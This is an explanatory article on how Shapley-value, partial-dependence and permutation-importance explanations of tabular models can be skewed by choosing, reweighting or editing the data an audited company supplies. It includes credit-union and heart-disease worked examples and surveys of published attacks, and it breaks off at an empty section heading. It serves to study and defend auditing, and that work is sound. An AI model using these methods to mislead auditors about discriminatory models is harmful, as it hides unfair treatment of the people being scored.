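# Manipulating Shapley-value and partial-dependence explanations through the choice of data

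## What do SHAP and partial-dependence plots measure, and where does the data enter?

Banks, insurers and courts use machine-learning models that turn a person's record, such as their income, age and past convictions, into a score. Many of these models are neural networks or collections of hundreds of decision trees, and nobody can tell by reading them how much a given feature affects the score. Explanation methods instead run a finished model on chosen inputs and summarise how its output responds. Two families of these methods are widely used for tabular data, which has one column per feature. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which splits a prediction into one contribution per feature and is also the name of the software library that computes these contributions. Partial-dependence (PD) plots, introduced by Jerome Friedman in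 2001, show how a model's average output changes as one feature varies.

Both methods need a dataset as well as a model. *Fooling Partial Dependence via Data Poisoning* (Baniecki, Kretowicz and Biecek, 2021) treats an explanation as a function of both, so changing either can change the explanation. This matters most when the explanation is used as evidence about discrimination. Sensitive features are those, such as sex, race or age, that a decision may not lawfully or properly depend on. A company whose model depends on one has a motive to produce an explanation that hides this, and in many audits the company also supplies the data.

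### One record against another

SHAP applies a rule from game theory, proposed by Lloyd Shapley in 1953, for dividing a joint payoff among the players who earned it. In SHAP, the players are the features and the payoff is the model's output. Shapley's rule compares teams with and without a given player, but most trained models cannot run with a feature absent. According to the SHAP documentation, the library therefore simulates a "missing" feature by giving it the values it takes in other records.

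The simplest case involves two records. Call the record whose prediction needs explaining x, and the comparison record, or baseline, z. Start from z and go through the features in a random order, switching each one from its value in z to its value in x. At every switch the model's output f moves by some amount, and the Shapley value of a feature is the average of its own movement over all possible orders:

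φᵢ(x, z) = average over orders of [ f(feature i and all earlier features from x, the rest from z) − f(only the earlier features from x, the rest from z) ]

Suppose a lender's model uses only sex and income. At an income of $50,000, a man scores 0.8 and a woman 0.6. At $30,000, a man scores 0.5 and a woman 0.4. Let x be the woman on $30,000 and z the man on $50,000, and suppose we change z into x one feature at a time. If we switch sex first, the score falls by 0.2 for sex and then by 0.2 for income. If we switch income first, it falls by 0.3 for income and then by 0.1 for sex. Averaging the two orders gives −0.15 for sex and −0.25 for income. The order matters because the model contains an interaction, meaning that the effect of one feature depends on the value of another. Being a woman lowers the score by 0.2 at the higher income and by 0.1 at the lower.

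The two values add up to −0.4, which is f(x) − f(z). Shapley values sum to this difference for any model and any number of features, because every order starts at f(z) and ends at f(x). The steps in each order therefore sum to the difference, and so do their averages. Lundberg and Lee call a property of this kind local accuracy. They proved that, among methods that write a prediction as a sum of feature contributions, only Shapley values combine it with two other reasonable requirements. Their proof assumes that the rule for filling in missing features has already been chosen, so it does not determine which record should serve as z.

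### From one pair to two groups

Since any single baseline is somewhat arbitrary, users of SHAP normally average over many. The records whose values stand in for missing features are the background data. The records whose predictions are being explained are the foreground data. Averaging φᵢ(x, z) over all background records z gives the familiar SHAP value for one person x. Averaging over the foreground as well gives what Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues (2022), in *Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling*, define as the global Shapley value:

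Φᵢ = average of φᵢ(x, z) over all pairs of a foreground record x and a background record z

The sum rule also holds for global Shapley values, which add up across all features to the model's average output on the foreground minus its average output on the background.

If the foreground is the women in a dataset and the background is the men, the global Shapley values sum to the difference between the two groups' average outputs. This difference is the demographic parity gap, a standard measure of unequal treatment. Laberge and colleagues trained models on the Adult Income data, 48,842 records from the 1994 US census, to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. Their neural networks gave women an average output about 0.20 lower than men's. The global Shapley values divide that −0.20 among the features. The value for sex measures how much of the gap comes from the model's direct use of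 sex, and the rest comes from the other features.

The division is useful because a gap alone does not show whether a model uses the sensitive feature. Laberge and colleagues illustrate this with simulated hiring for a job that involves carrying heavy objects. Hiring depends only on height and muscle mass, yet 73% of the men and 11% of the women get the job. Any accurate model of such data will show a large gap. A company could fairly argue that its model relies on strength, and the global Shapley value of sex is meant to test that claim. The test is narrow, though, because a model that ignores sex but relies on a close substitute for it can produce the same gap while the Shapley value of sex is zero.

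### Partial dependence and importance scores

A PD plot comes from a simpler operation. To find the partial dependence of feature c at the value v, take a dataset of N records, overwrite feature c with v in every one of them, run the model on the altered records and average the outputs:

PD(v) = (1/N) × [ f(record 1 with c = v) + … + f(record N with c = v) ]

Repeating this for a range of values gives a curve. In the lending example, if half the people in the dataset earn $50,000 and half earn $30,000, the partial dependence is 0.65 for "man" and 0.50 for "woman". If the dataset includes only people earning $30,000, the same model gives 0.5 and 0.4. *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2024) notes that when a feature's effect simply adds to those of the other features, the curve recovers that effect up to a constant. When the feature interacts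 with others, the curve is an average of different effects, weighted by how often each occurs in the dataset.

Importance scores rank features instead of plotting a curve. One common score is the average absolute SHAP value of a feature across many predictions. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) rank genes this way in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*. This score can differ a good deal from the global Shapley value, which keeps the signs. If a feature raises some people's scores and lowers others' by as much, its signed average is near zero, but its mean absolute SHAP value is well above zero. Another score, permutation importance, does not use Shapley values. It shuffles one column of a dataset, so that each person receives somebody else's value, and measures how much the model's error grows. The dataset must therefore contain the true outcomes as well as the features.

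| Explanation | Records that enter the calculation | Usual supplier in an audit |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP value of one prediction | One foreground record and the background data | Audited party, which holds both |
| Global Shapley value | Foreground and background data, for example two demographic groups | Audited party, as samples from a private dataset |
| Mean absolute SHAP value | Background data and every record whose SHAP values enter the average | Audited party |
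| Partial dependence | One dataset, often the training data | Audited party |
| Permutation importance | One dataset with true outcomes | Audited party |

The right-hand column would change if an auditor used its own dataset. But in regulated industries, the party under examination often prepares the explanation too. For example, according to Xin and colleagues, the association of US state insurance commissioners issued guidance in 2022 that insurers that set rates with tree-based models should supply plots of how each predictor relates to the outcome. The association also recommended variable importance plots. A regulator who receives only the finished plots sees less of the underlying records than an auditor who computes the plots.

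### Two ways to fill in a missing feature

The switching procedure described above is interventional SHAP, which takes the missing values from background records without regard to the values already in place. Observational SHAP fills in the missing features conditionally on the known ones, so if the known age is 20, it averages over the incomes of 20-year-olds. With S for the set of known features, the interventional version averages f(x_S, Z), where Z comes from the whole background, and the observational version averages f(X) over records for which X_S = x_S. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP as the observational version, but because the conditional average is hard to compute, they approximated it by assuming that features are independent, which gives the interventional version. Features in data about people are seldom independent, and Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in *Local Additive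 Feature Attribution* that the two versions agree only under independence.

Chen and colleagues demonstrated the difference in a 2020 experiment. They used US health survey data on 25,535 people to train a linear model that predicted death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Body mass index was not an input, so interventional SHAP gave it no credit, but observational SHAP gave it some because it correlates with features the model uses.

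Both answers are valid. In the same paper, loan applicants who could reset their most important features to average values lowered their predicted risk of default much faster by following the interventional ranking than the observational one. The observational ranking was better at identifying which 40 of 1,000 genes determined a simulated drug response. Chen and colleagues conclude that the choice depends on whether the user wants to learn about the model or about the world the data describe.

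Interventional SHAP is the natural choice for an auditor who wants to know whether a model uses sex, because a feature that the model ignores always gets zero. However, it runs the model on combinations of feature values that may never occur, such as a 20-year-old with thirty years of work experience. Observational SHAP is also useful in audits, since it can give a nonzero value to an excluded sensitive feature when the model relies on its correlates. It needs an estimate of how the features depend on one another, and that estimate also comes from data that somebody has to provide.

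Most of the SHAP library uses the interventional method, with an exception for decision-tree models. According to the SHAP documentation, the tree explainer uses that method if the user passes in background data; otherwise it uses counts, stored in the model, of how many training records went down each branch. In the second case, the data enters only through training, so there is no separate background dataset to choose.

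### Why the samples are small

Exact Shapley values take a lot of computation. A model with d features has 2ᵈ possible sets of known features, or about 33,000 for 15 features and over a billion for 30. Faster algorithms exist for some kinds of model, such as decision trees, but they still have to average over every pair of records from the two groups. Two groups of 20,000 people each make 400 million pairs. The usual solution is to draw M records from each group and average over the M × M pairs, which is 10,000 pairs when M = 100. The error of this estimate shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√M, and statistical theory gives a margin of error for it, but both results require the draw to be random.

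The SHAP library's defaults and recommendations favour small background samples. In 2022 Laberge and colleagues reported that two of its main explainers, the exact one and the one for trees, picked 100 records at random whenever a background dataset was larger than that. The current SHAP documentation still gives 100 as the default maximum for the component that masks features independently of one another. Since version 0.52.0, of 28 May 2026, the library logs a message when it cuts the background down, according to SHAP's *Release notes*. A user can raise the limit, but the explainer then takes longer to run. For larger problems with the general-purpose explainer, the library's recommended background is a single reference record or a summary made of cluster centres, either of which represents the whole population with even fewer rows.

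Cost is only one reason for sharing a sample. The other is confidentiality, and it shapes the audit itself.

### The audit setting

Three groups have a stake in an audit of this kind. The audited party, a company or developer, holds the model and the data and regards both as private. The auditor, who may be a regulator or an outside firm, can send inputs to the model and see the outputs but cannot look inside. The people the model scores, such as borrowers or defendants, typically see neither the model nor the data and depend on the auditor to notice problems.

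Laberge and colleagues describe how such an audit might run. The auditor first asks for the model's outputs on the company's whole dataset, separated by the sensitive feature, which the company can provide without revealing any other column. From these outputs the auditor computes the demographic parity gap and finds that one group does worse. The company replies that legitimate features account for the difference. To check this, the auditor wants to compute global Shapley values with one group as foreground and the other as background, which requires complete records. The company objects on privacy grounds, and they agree on a sample of M records from each group. The auditor then runs SHAP on the sample, querying the model as needed. If the value for the sensitive feature is large, the company may not deploy the model, but if it is small, the company can keep arguing that the gap has an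 acceptable cause.

In this arrangement, the size of the gap depends on outputs for everybody, but its division among the features depends on a few hundred records that the company picked. The auditor could therefore get the wrong answer even after doing the computation itself with standard software and the genuine model. The scenario is hypothetical, and real audits will differ in what the auditor gets to see. Baniecki and colleagues assume a weaker auditor, who receives the entire dataset from the developer and has no independent record to compare it with.

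### Changing the data or changing the model

An audited party can make an explanation misleading by manipulating either the model or the data. Most of the early research dealt with the model. The best-known example is the scaffolding attack from *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019), which wraps a discriminatory model in a detector. The detector recognises the artificial, mixed records that SHAP generates and sends them to a harmless rule, while records of real people still go to the discriminatory model. The paper tested the attack on data about 6,172 Florida defendants with scores from COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending. The underlying model decided by race alone, but the attack removed race from first place in SHAP's ranking for 84% of the test records.

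*Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (2022) presents a defence that looks for anomalous behaviour, and it mitigated the attack on several datasets. In *SHLIME* (2025), Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues repeated the original experiment on the Florida data and got nearly identical results. Xin and colleagues had already extended the attack to PD plots. Their altered model behaves differently only on the unlikely combinations of features that such a plot creates, and it keeps almost all of its predictions for real cases.

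Altering the model and altering the data leave evidence in different places. With an altered model, as Xin and colleagues stress, the auditor may inspect the dataset freely and find nothing wrong with it; the evidence is in how the model treats unrealistic inputs. Someone who alters the data doesn't need a wrapper or a detector. The audited model is the one in use, and it returns its true output for every query, so testing it on artificial records reveals no strange behaviour. Any evidence is in the records, and the auditor can look for it only by comparing them with something the audited party did not choose.

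## Why can new data change the explanation of a fixed model?

SHAP values, PD curves and importance scores are all averages over records. When SHAP compares a particular woman with a particular man, the model alone determines how much of the difference between their predictions is attributed to sex. But the dataset determines which comparisons enter the average and how often, so someone can change the average by changing the dataset, without changing the model.

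### One value per background record

An interventional SHAP value is an average of comparisons with single background records, as Merrick and Taly proved in *The Explanation Game* (2019). Let ψⱼ (psi) be the value of the sensitive feature s when record j is the only background record, averaged over the foreground if that contains several people. Let wⱼ be the weight of record j, with all the weights adding up to 1. The global Shapley value of s is then

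Φₛ = w₁ψ₁ + w₂ψ₂ + … + w_N ψ_N

Normally every record has the same weight, 1/N, but unequal weights also occur in routine use. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) notes that a background made of cluster centres is weighted by cluster. A company that shares a sample also sets the weights if it picks some records with a higher probability than others. Laberge and colleagues proved that the value computed from such a sample approaches the weighted sum above as the sample grows. Since the ψⱼ do not depend on the weights, the company can compute them once and then search for weights that give the explanation it wants.

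### Two men with the same score

Suppose a credit union scores loan applicants with the model

f = 0.1 + 0.4·s·h + 0.4·m

where s is 1 for men and 0 for women, h is 1 for homeowners, and m is 1 for existing members. Men gain 0.4 from owning a home and women gain nothing, so the model discriminates by sex, but only among homeowners. The applicant is a woman with neither a home nor a membership, x = (0, 0, 0), and she scores 0.1. The background consists of two men. One owns a home but is not a member, (1, 1, 0), and the other is a member who does not own a home, (1, 0, 1). Both score 0.5.

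Suppose we change the homeowner's record into the applicant's, one feature at a time. If we switch s first, the score falls from 0.5 to 0.1, and switching h afterwards changes nothing. If we switch h first, h accounts for the whole drop of 0.4. Averaging the two orders gives s and h −0.2 each. If we start from the member's record instead, s has no effect in any order, because neither the member nor the applicant owns a home, and the whole −0.4 is assigned to m.

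| Feature | Against the homeowner | Against the member | Weights 0.5 and 0.5 | Weights 0.1 and 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s (sex) | −0.2 | 0 | −0.1 | −0.02 |
| h (home) | −0.2 | 0 | −0.1 | −0.02 |
| m (membership) | 0 | −0.4 | −0.2 | −0.36 |
| Sum | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 |

The new weights cut the value for sex by four fifths. Both men score 0.5, so the background has the same distribution of scores under either set of weights, and an auditor who checks only the scores will find nothing wrong. But the share of homeowners falls from 50% to 10%, and the share of members rises from 50% to 90%. Because the values must still add up to −0.4, whatever s and h lose goes to m.

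The manipulation works because the background data contains people with the same score but different values of ψ. This is common, since many combinations of features can produce the same score.

The PD of sex changes too. With s set to 1, both men keep their score of 0.5, so the average is 0.50 under either set of weights. With s set to 0, the homeowner's score drops to 0.1 and the member's stays at 0.5, so the average is 0.30 under equal weights and 0.46 under the new ones. The new weights therefore reduce the gap between the two points of the curve from 0.20 to 0.04.

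The calculations are all correct, and −0.02 is the Shapley value for a background in which one man in ten owns a home. That value misleads only an auditor who believes that the background represents the credit union's male applicants.

### How far a value can move

A simple limit applies to any change of weights:

change in Φₛ ≤ (largest ψⱼ − smallest ψⱼ) × total variation distance

The total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the old and new weights, which equals the total weight that moves from some records to others. Moving weight from one record to another changes the average by that weight times the difference between their ψ values, and no difference can exceed the range. In the example, a weight of 0.4 moves and the range is 0.2, so s can change by at most 0.08. It changes by exactly that much, from −0.1 to −0.02.

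Total variation distance also equals the largest change in the share of any group of records. Here that group is the homeowners, whose share falls by 40 percentage points. So to change a value a lot, a company has to change some group's share a lot, although the auditor may have no reason to check that group.

The new average must also lie between the smallest and largest ψⱼ. If all of them are clearly negative, no weighting of the same records can bring the average to zero. If some are positive and some negative, the company can choose the sign of the average. Merrick and Taly found such a case in 2019 when they explained a bicycle-rental model's prediction of 210 rentals in a certain hour. The time of day had the largest value of any feature in over 60% of the comparisons with single records, but its average value was only 3 rentals because the positive and negative values cancelled out.

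The limit applies to the probabilities with which a company draws records. It can't be used to judge one finished sample, because picking 100 records out of 10,000 moves 99% of the weight even when the draw is fair. The limit also applies to altered records. Replacing a tenth of the background with invented people moves a tenth of the weight, but these people may have ψ values outside the original range.

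Published theory addressed changes to the data fairly late. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (Lin, Covert and Lee, 2023) derives limits on how much Shapley values can change when the explained record or the model changes, but does not cover changes to the background. For PD, *On the Robustness of Global Feature Effect Explanations* (Baniecki, Casalicchio and colleagues, 2024) proves that new data can move a point on the curve by at most 2B times the total variation distance, where B is the model's largest absolute output. This limit is loose. In the credit-union model, B is 0.9 and the distance is 0.4, so the theorem allows the PD at s = 0 to move by 0.72, and a tighter version in the same paper allows 0.40. It moved by 0.16, which is exactly what the range argument gives, because the two scores at s = 0 differ by 0.4 and 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16.

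### Why this attack needs interactions

Reweighting the two men changes the value of s only because the effect of sex depends on home ownership. Consider instead an additive model, whose output is a sum of separate functions of single features, f = g₁(x₁) + … + g_d(x_d). Its PD curve for feature c is that feature's own function plus a constant:

PD(v) = g_c(v) + K

where K is the average of all the other functions over the dataset. New data changes K, which slides the whole curve up or down. In *Fooling Partial Dependence via Data Poisoning*, Baniecki and colleagues preferred to compare centred curves, from which they had subtracted the curve's own mean, so that an attack would have to change the shape. The subtraction removes K. The centred curve of an additive model is therefore the same for every dataset, as long as the plotted values of v stay the same.

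When features interact, new data can even reverse a partial dependence curve. The 2024 robustness paper gives an example with two features, in which the model outputs 1 if both have the same sign and 0 otherwise. The partial dependence of the first feature at a positive value is the share of records in which the second is positive, and at a negative value it is the share in which the second is negative. If the second feature is spread evenly between −1 and 1, the curve is flat at 0.5. If it is spread evenly between −1 and 3, the curve rises from 0.25 to 0.75, and if it is spread evenly between −3 and 1, the curve falls from 0.75 to 0.25.

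A similar argument applies to SHAP. If s does not interact with any other feature, switching it from 1 to 0 changes the output by the same amount in every record and in every feature order. Suppose all the foreground records have s = 0 and all the background records have s = 1, as in an audit that compares women with men. Then all the ψⱼ are equal, so reweighting the men cannot change the SHAP value of s, even if the other features interact with each other. When s does interact with other features, the variation in its effect limits how much reweighting can change its SHAP value. For example, if switching s changes the output by between −0.4 and 0, depending on the rest of the record, every ψⱼ lies in that range.

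This protection covers only features that have a single value throughout the background. Membership does not interact with any other feature in the credit-union model, but its Shapley value still went from −0.2 to −0.36 because the share of members in the background rose. Sex would also lose this protection if the background contained both sexes. In a model that adds 0.4 for men, the applicant's Shapley value for sex is −0.4 times the share of men in the background, so the company can move it toward zero by adding women.

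Nearly all complex models have interactions, and neural networks and large tree ensembles usually have many. This is consistent with Baniecki and colleagues' finding that PD was easier to manipulate in more complex models.

### Choosing the comparison group

If the company fills the background with only women, switching s for a woman replaces a value with the same value, so s receives exactly zero. This holds for any model, even one that decides by sex alone. It also holds for observational SHAP, because restricting an all-female background to women excludes nobody. A lender that explained each woman's rejection by comparing her with other women could describe this as comparing like with like, and sex would never appear as a reason in its explanations.

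No background is neutral. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes SHAP values as answers to the question "Why f(x) rather than f(r)?", where r comes from the background. Merrick and Taly conclude that users should deliberately choose the comparison that fits what they want to know. In one of their 2019 examples, a loan model rejected a high-income borrower with a predicted default risk of 0.28. With the whole dataset as the background, the borrower's credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio all had SHAP values of 0.00. With only accepted applications, the values were 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03. Merrick and Taly consider the second comparison more apt, because other rejected applications are irrelevant to why this one failed. An auditor could reasonably agree, but the example also shows that a company may have a good argument for a background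 that happens to suit its interests.

The comparison group made a bigger difference in their example from the Adult Income data. They explained why a model gave a low score to a well-educated person, first computing the person's values against many single records and then sorting those records into five clusters with similar values. Three of the model's five features are shown here:

| Background | Share of records | Average output | Marital status | Education | Capital gain |
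|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster 1 | 10.2% | 0.67 | −0.28 | −0.15 | −0.01 |
| Cluster 2 | 55.3% | 0.04 | −0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Cluster 3 | 4.4% | 0.99 | −0.12 | −0.06 | −0.70 |
| Cluster 4 | 28.0% | 0.31 | −0.21 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Cluster 5 | 2.1% | 0.67 | −0.14 | −0.47 | 0.01 |
| All records | 100% | 0.24 | −0.10 | −0.01 | −0.03 |

Weighting the clusters by their shares reproduces the bottom row, up to rounding. A background drawn only from cluster 2 would make every feature look irrelevant, but comparing scores would expose the choice because the average output would be 0.04 instead of 0.24. Clusters 1 and 5 are more like the two men in the credit-union example. Both have an average output of 0.67, but marital status matters most against cluster 1 and education matters most against cluster 5. Moving all of cluster 1's weight to cluster 5 would leave the average output at 0.24 but change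 the attribution for education from −0.01 to about −0.04 and for marital status from −0.10 to −0.09.

That shift is modest because only a tenth of the weight moves. Merrick and Taly also formed the clusters to have different explanations, so explanations would probably differ less between ordinary groups, such as age bands.

### Choosing whom to explain

Someone can also manipulate a global explanation by choosing the foreground, the people whose predictions are explained. *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (2024) points out that most global importance scores, including the mean absolute SHAP value, are sample averages of scores for individual data points. Choosing the people therefore sets the weights in that average.

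In the credit-union example, with the two men still as an equally weighted background, the SHAP value of sex is −0.1 for a woman without a home, −0.3 for a woman who owns one, and zero for any man. The mean absolute SHAP value of sex can be anything from 0, if the company explains only men, to 0.3, if it explains only female homeowners. A foreground of 90% men and 10% women without homes gives 0.01. The mean would depend on the foreground even without an interaction between sex and home ownership. If the model simply added 0.4 for men, the mean would be 0.4 times the share of women in the foreground. A company could get a low mean without intending to, for example by explaining only its approved loans when most of them went to men.

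The background affects this score differently. SHAP averages over the background before the absolute value is taken, so positive and negative comparisons can cancel within one person's explanation. Changing the background weights can move the mean absolute value by at most the total variation distance between the old and new weights times the widest range of ψ for any one person in the foreground.

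### Permutation importance

Permutation importance is an average over pairs of records, because a shuffle in effect draws each new value from the feature's overall distribution, as *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (2026) notes. Record i supplies the true outcome and all the other features, and record k supplies the new value of s:

importance of s = sum over all i and k of wᵢ·wₖ × [ error on record i with s taken from k − error on record i ]

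Each record can serve in either role, so the weights appear twice in the formula. The largest possible change is therefore twice the product of the bracketed term's range and the total variation distance.

Suppose the credit union's scores are accurate probabilities of repayment, half its applicants are women, and women own homes as often as men do. Measure error as the squared difference between score and outcome. Shuffling s gives half the people the other sex's value. For each homeowner whose value changes, the score moves by 0.4 and the expected squared error rises by 0.16. The importance of sex is therefore 0.04 if half the applicants own homes and 0.008 if a tenth do. In a dataset with only one sex, it is zero for every model. The importance of sex can change with the data even in an additive model, because it depends on how often two randomly chosen people differ in s. For a model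 that adds 0.4 for men, it is 0.08 with equal numbers of men and women, and 0.029 if women are a tenth of the dataset.

When an explanation uses true outcomes, the company gains a means of manipulation that SHAP and PD do not offer. A male homeowner scores 0.5 but would score 0.1 with a woman's value of s. If he repaid his loan, this change raises his squared error from 0.25 to 0.81. If he defaulted, it lowers the error from 0.25 to 0.01. When half of these men repay, as the score predicts, the error rises by the expected 0.16 on average. If the company selects male homeowners so that only 30% of them repaid, the increases and decreases cancel. The model's error with the men's actual value of s is 0.25 in either case, because 0.5 is equally far from both outcomes. However, an auditor could notice that fewer of the selected men repaid than the model predicted.

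No published attack seems to have manipulated permutation importance by changing only the data used for the explanation. Baniecki and Biecek (2023), in *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence*, list three such attacks on SHAP or PD and none on permutation importance. Xin and colleagues present their model-altering attack as a threat to permutation-based methods in general, but demonstrate it on PD plots. More recent criticism has focused on a different weakness. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) objects that shuffling creates impossible people, such as retired children, and proposes restricted shuffles that avoid them. Even with restricted shuffles, a company could choose the records, because the score would still be an average over the dataset it supplied.

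## How does altering records bend an explanation?

Reweighting real records can move an average only within the range of values those records produce, but editing the records removes that limit. Baniecki and colleagues built the first attack of this kind on PD plots in 2021 and published it in 2022. In their scenario, a developer with a finished model must give an auditor a dataset for plotting the effect of one feature. The developer first edits other columns until the plot has the desired shape.

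The plotted feature's column stays unchanged. Editing it would have no effect, since the PD calculation overwrites that column in every record. An auditor who checks the sex column because they are worried about sex discrimination will find the correct entry for every person.

### Two objectives

With N records and P columns, a PD curve is a function of N × P numbers, and the attacker searches for numbers that give a better curve. "Better" needs a measure of the gap between two curves a and b. Baniecki and colleagues used the average squared difference over the I feature values at which they computed the curve:

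‖a − b‖ = (1/I) × [ (a₁ − b₁)² + … + (a_I − b_I)² ]

In a targeted attack, the developer draws a target curve T, such as one that falls with age, and looks for the edited dataset X that minimizes ‖PD(X) − T‖. The paper's other objective, called a robustness check, has no target. The search is instead for the X that maximizes ‖PD(X) − PD(X′)‖, where X′ is the original data. The targeted attack suits a developer who wants the auditor to see a particular curve. The robustness check measures how fragile a model's curve is, so researchers can use it to compare models.

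Both objectives use centred curves by default, so that a search cannot score well just by sliding the whole curve up or down. Baniecki and colleagues tested this on a neural network with three layers of 32 neurons. On each of two datasets, they ran the robustness check 30 times with centring and 30 times without. The uncentred curves mostly moved up or down, while the centred ones changed shape. Most of the other models they tried behaved the same way.

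### Two searches

The more general search is a genetic algorithm, which needs only the model's outputs. It starts with many copies of the dataset and adds random noise to each. In every round, it builds new copies by combining columns from pairs of existing copies and adds more noise. It then computes the PD curve of each copy and mostly keeps the copies that come closest to the objective. The developer can hold chosen columns fixed or keep every value within its column's original range. The procedure does not depend on the type of model or on how the explanation works, so it can also attack other explanations that use a dataset.

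For models whose outputs change smoothly with their inputs, such as neural networks, gradient descent is faster and more accurate. Gradient descent normally adjusts a model's parameters to fit the data. Here the model stays fixed and the data moves. In a targeted attack without centring, the effect of a small change to the entry in row i and column j is

∂loss/∂Xᵢⱼ = (2 / (N·I)) × sum over v of [ PD(v) − T(v) ] × ∂f(record i with c = v)/∂Xᵢⱼ

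The algorithm repeatedly shifts every entry a little in the direction that lowers the loss. It therefore makes the biggest edits to entries that strongly affect the model's output at the points where the curve is furthest from the target.

With centring, the last factor becomes the model's slope in column j at v, minus the average of that slope over all v. In an additive model, this difference is zero for every entry, so the search cannot change any entry.

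### Bending the curves for age and sex

The first test used artificial data based on a formula that Friedman devised, with inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the outcome

y = 10 sin(π·x₁·x₂) + 20(x₃ − 0.5)² + 10x₄ + 5x₅

Baniecki and colleagues attacked the curve for x₁. In the formula, x₁ interacts only with x₂, so altering the x₂ values can reshape this curve without changing the function. If x₂ is 0 in every record, the true curve for x₁ is flat. If x₂ is 0.5, the curve climbs by 10 from end to end, and if x₂ is 1, it climbs by 10 to the midpoint and then falls all the way back. With the original, evenly spread x₂, it climbs by about 7.2 and then dips slightly.

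The second dataset covers heart disease and comes from the machine-learning repository at the University of California, Irvine (UCI). It has five continuous and eight categorical features, and the attack did not alter the categorical ones. On both datasets, the attack ran gradient descent 30 times against neural networks of several sizes. The targeted attack could make a rising curve fall or a falling one rise, and repeated runs gave almost identical results. Without a target, the runs tended to end at one of two opposite curves. Larger networks were much easier to manipulate.

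The next experiment used a support vector machine, another common type of classifier, trained on the heart data, to show what an auditor would see. Editing two columns, resting blood pressure and maximum heart rate, made the predicted risk appear to rise with age in one version of the dataset and fall with age in another. The model and the patients' ages were the same in both.

In the example about sex, they supposed that the model should not take a patient's sex into account, and edited three columns of the data. One edited version hid the model's dependence on sex, giving a PD of about 0.5 for both sexes. Another exaggerated the dependence by raising the PD to about 0.7 for one sex, which could help someone who wanted to make a model look unfair.

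The edits looked small when Baniecki and colleagues measured them with the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and, on its usual scale, 1 for distributions with no values in common. Averaged over the variables, the distance was 0.027 for the rising age curve and 0.021 for the falling one. For sex, it was 0.026 in the concealed version and 0.023 in the exaggerated one.

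These figures understate the change because they compare one column at a time, while a PD curve depends on how values combine within a record. The limit on reweighting from the previous section applies to those combinations. Because the model's outputs lie between 0 and 1, a point on the curve can differ by 0.2 between two datasets only if their total variation distance is at least 0.2. The curves for the concealed and exaggerated datasets differ by about 0.2 at one point, so at least about a fifth of the weight must be on different combinations of values, even though each column on its own looks nearly unchanged.

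### Which models bend most

Baniecki and colleagues compared types of model by running the robustness check with the genetic algorithm six times for each model. The scores below are for the age curve in the heart data. They are average squared differences multiplied by a million, so the last column converts them to a typical change in predicted probability.

| Model | Score (mean ± standard deviation) | Typical movement of the curve |
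|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 2 ± 3 | 0.001 |
| Random forest | 20 ± 5 | 0.004 |
| Gradient boosting | 77 ± 28 | 0.009 |
| Nearest neighbours | 133 ± 21 | 0.012 |
| Support vector machine | 451 ± 25 | 0.021 |
| Neural network | 501 ± 52 | 0.022 |
| Single decision tree | 798 ± 192 | 0.028 |

The linear model's curve hardly moved, as expected from the argument about additive models, and the decision tree scored about 400 times as high. But even the tree's curve moved by less than three percentage points. The ranking is more informative than the sizes, which depend on how long the search runs and which columns it is allowed to edit. The ranking also varies between tasks. On the Friedman data, the support vector machine had the highest average of all the models, but its six runs gave very different results (576 ± 580 as reported, on a different scale).

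On the heart data, adding trees made gradient boosting easier to manipulate and random forests harder to manipulate. As each model grew from 10 to 320 trees, the boosted model's score rose from 1 to 321, while the forest's fell from 62 to 13. Baniecki and colleagues attribute the contrast to the trade-off between bias and variance. Each new tree in a boosted model corrects the errors of the earlier ones, so the model fits finer detail. A random forest averages trees trained separately, so more trees smooth out their individual quirks. On the Friedman data, the boosted model's score rose from 57 to 189, while the forest's stayed at roughly 220. The paper's general conclusion that complex models are easier to manipulate is therefore right only if complexity means something other than size, since a forest of 320 trees is far larger than a single tree but has a much steadier curve.

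The attack generally worked better on neural networks trained on data with added columns of random noise. In tests on networks of seven sizes, adding eight noise columns raised the average score for all seven on the heart data and for six of the seven on the Friedman data. For the network with three layers of 32 neurons, the heart score rose from 41 to 227. The largest network's score rose from 134 to 311, but with a standard deviation of 283, so that increase is uncertain. The scores probably rose because the networks learned accidental interactions with the noise, which gave the search more entries worth editing.

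The same experiments are also useful for finding interactions, because the columns that a search has to edit are a clue to which features interact with the plotted one. In the heart example, the edited columns suggested that blood pressure and maximum heart rate shape the apparent effect of age.

### Records of people who could not exist

Baniecki and colleagues acknowledged that their attack assumes the auditor has no access to the original data. They used small datasets, although they noted that practitioners often compute explanations from only 100 to 1,000 records. They held categorical features fixed and skipped the Adult Income and COMPAS data because those consist mainly of such features. Their objective has no penalty for changing the data a lot or for shifting the model's average prediction, and they suggested adding one to leave less evidence of the attack.

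The missing penalty matters because the genetic algorithm adds noise to each column independently, while columns in real data are often correlated. Maximum heart rate, for instance, tends to fall with age. If a search raises heart rates and leaves ages alone, it can create a 75-year-old with the maximum heart rate of a 25-year-old. Keeping every value within its column's original range does not prevent this, because the age and the heart rate each occur in the data, though never in the same person.

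Checking columns one at a time can easily miss this damage. Suppose two features, measured in standard deviations, have a correlation of 0.9, and each receives independent noise half as large as its spread. The standard deviation of each column grows by only 12%, but the correlation drops to 0.72 and the typical gap between a person's two values grows by 87%. An auditor who looks at histograms of each column might well miss the noise, while a scatter plot of the two columns would show many people far from the usual pattern.

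Impossible combinations are suspicious in the dataset that the company hands over, where every row is supposed to describe a real person. PD and interventional SHAP also create such combinations during the calculation, even from unaltered data, so their presence there is not suspicious in itself.

### The same search against SHAP

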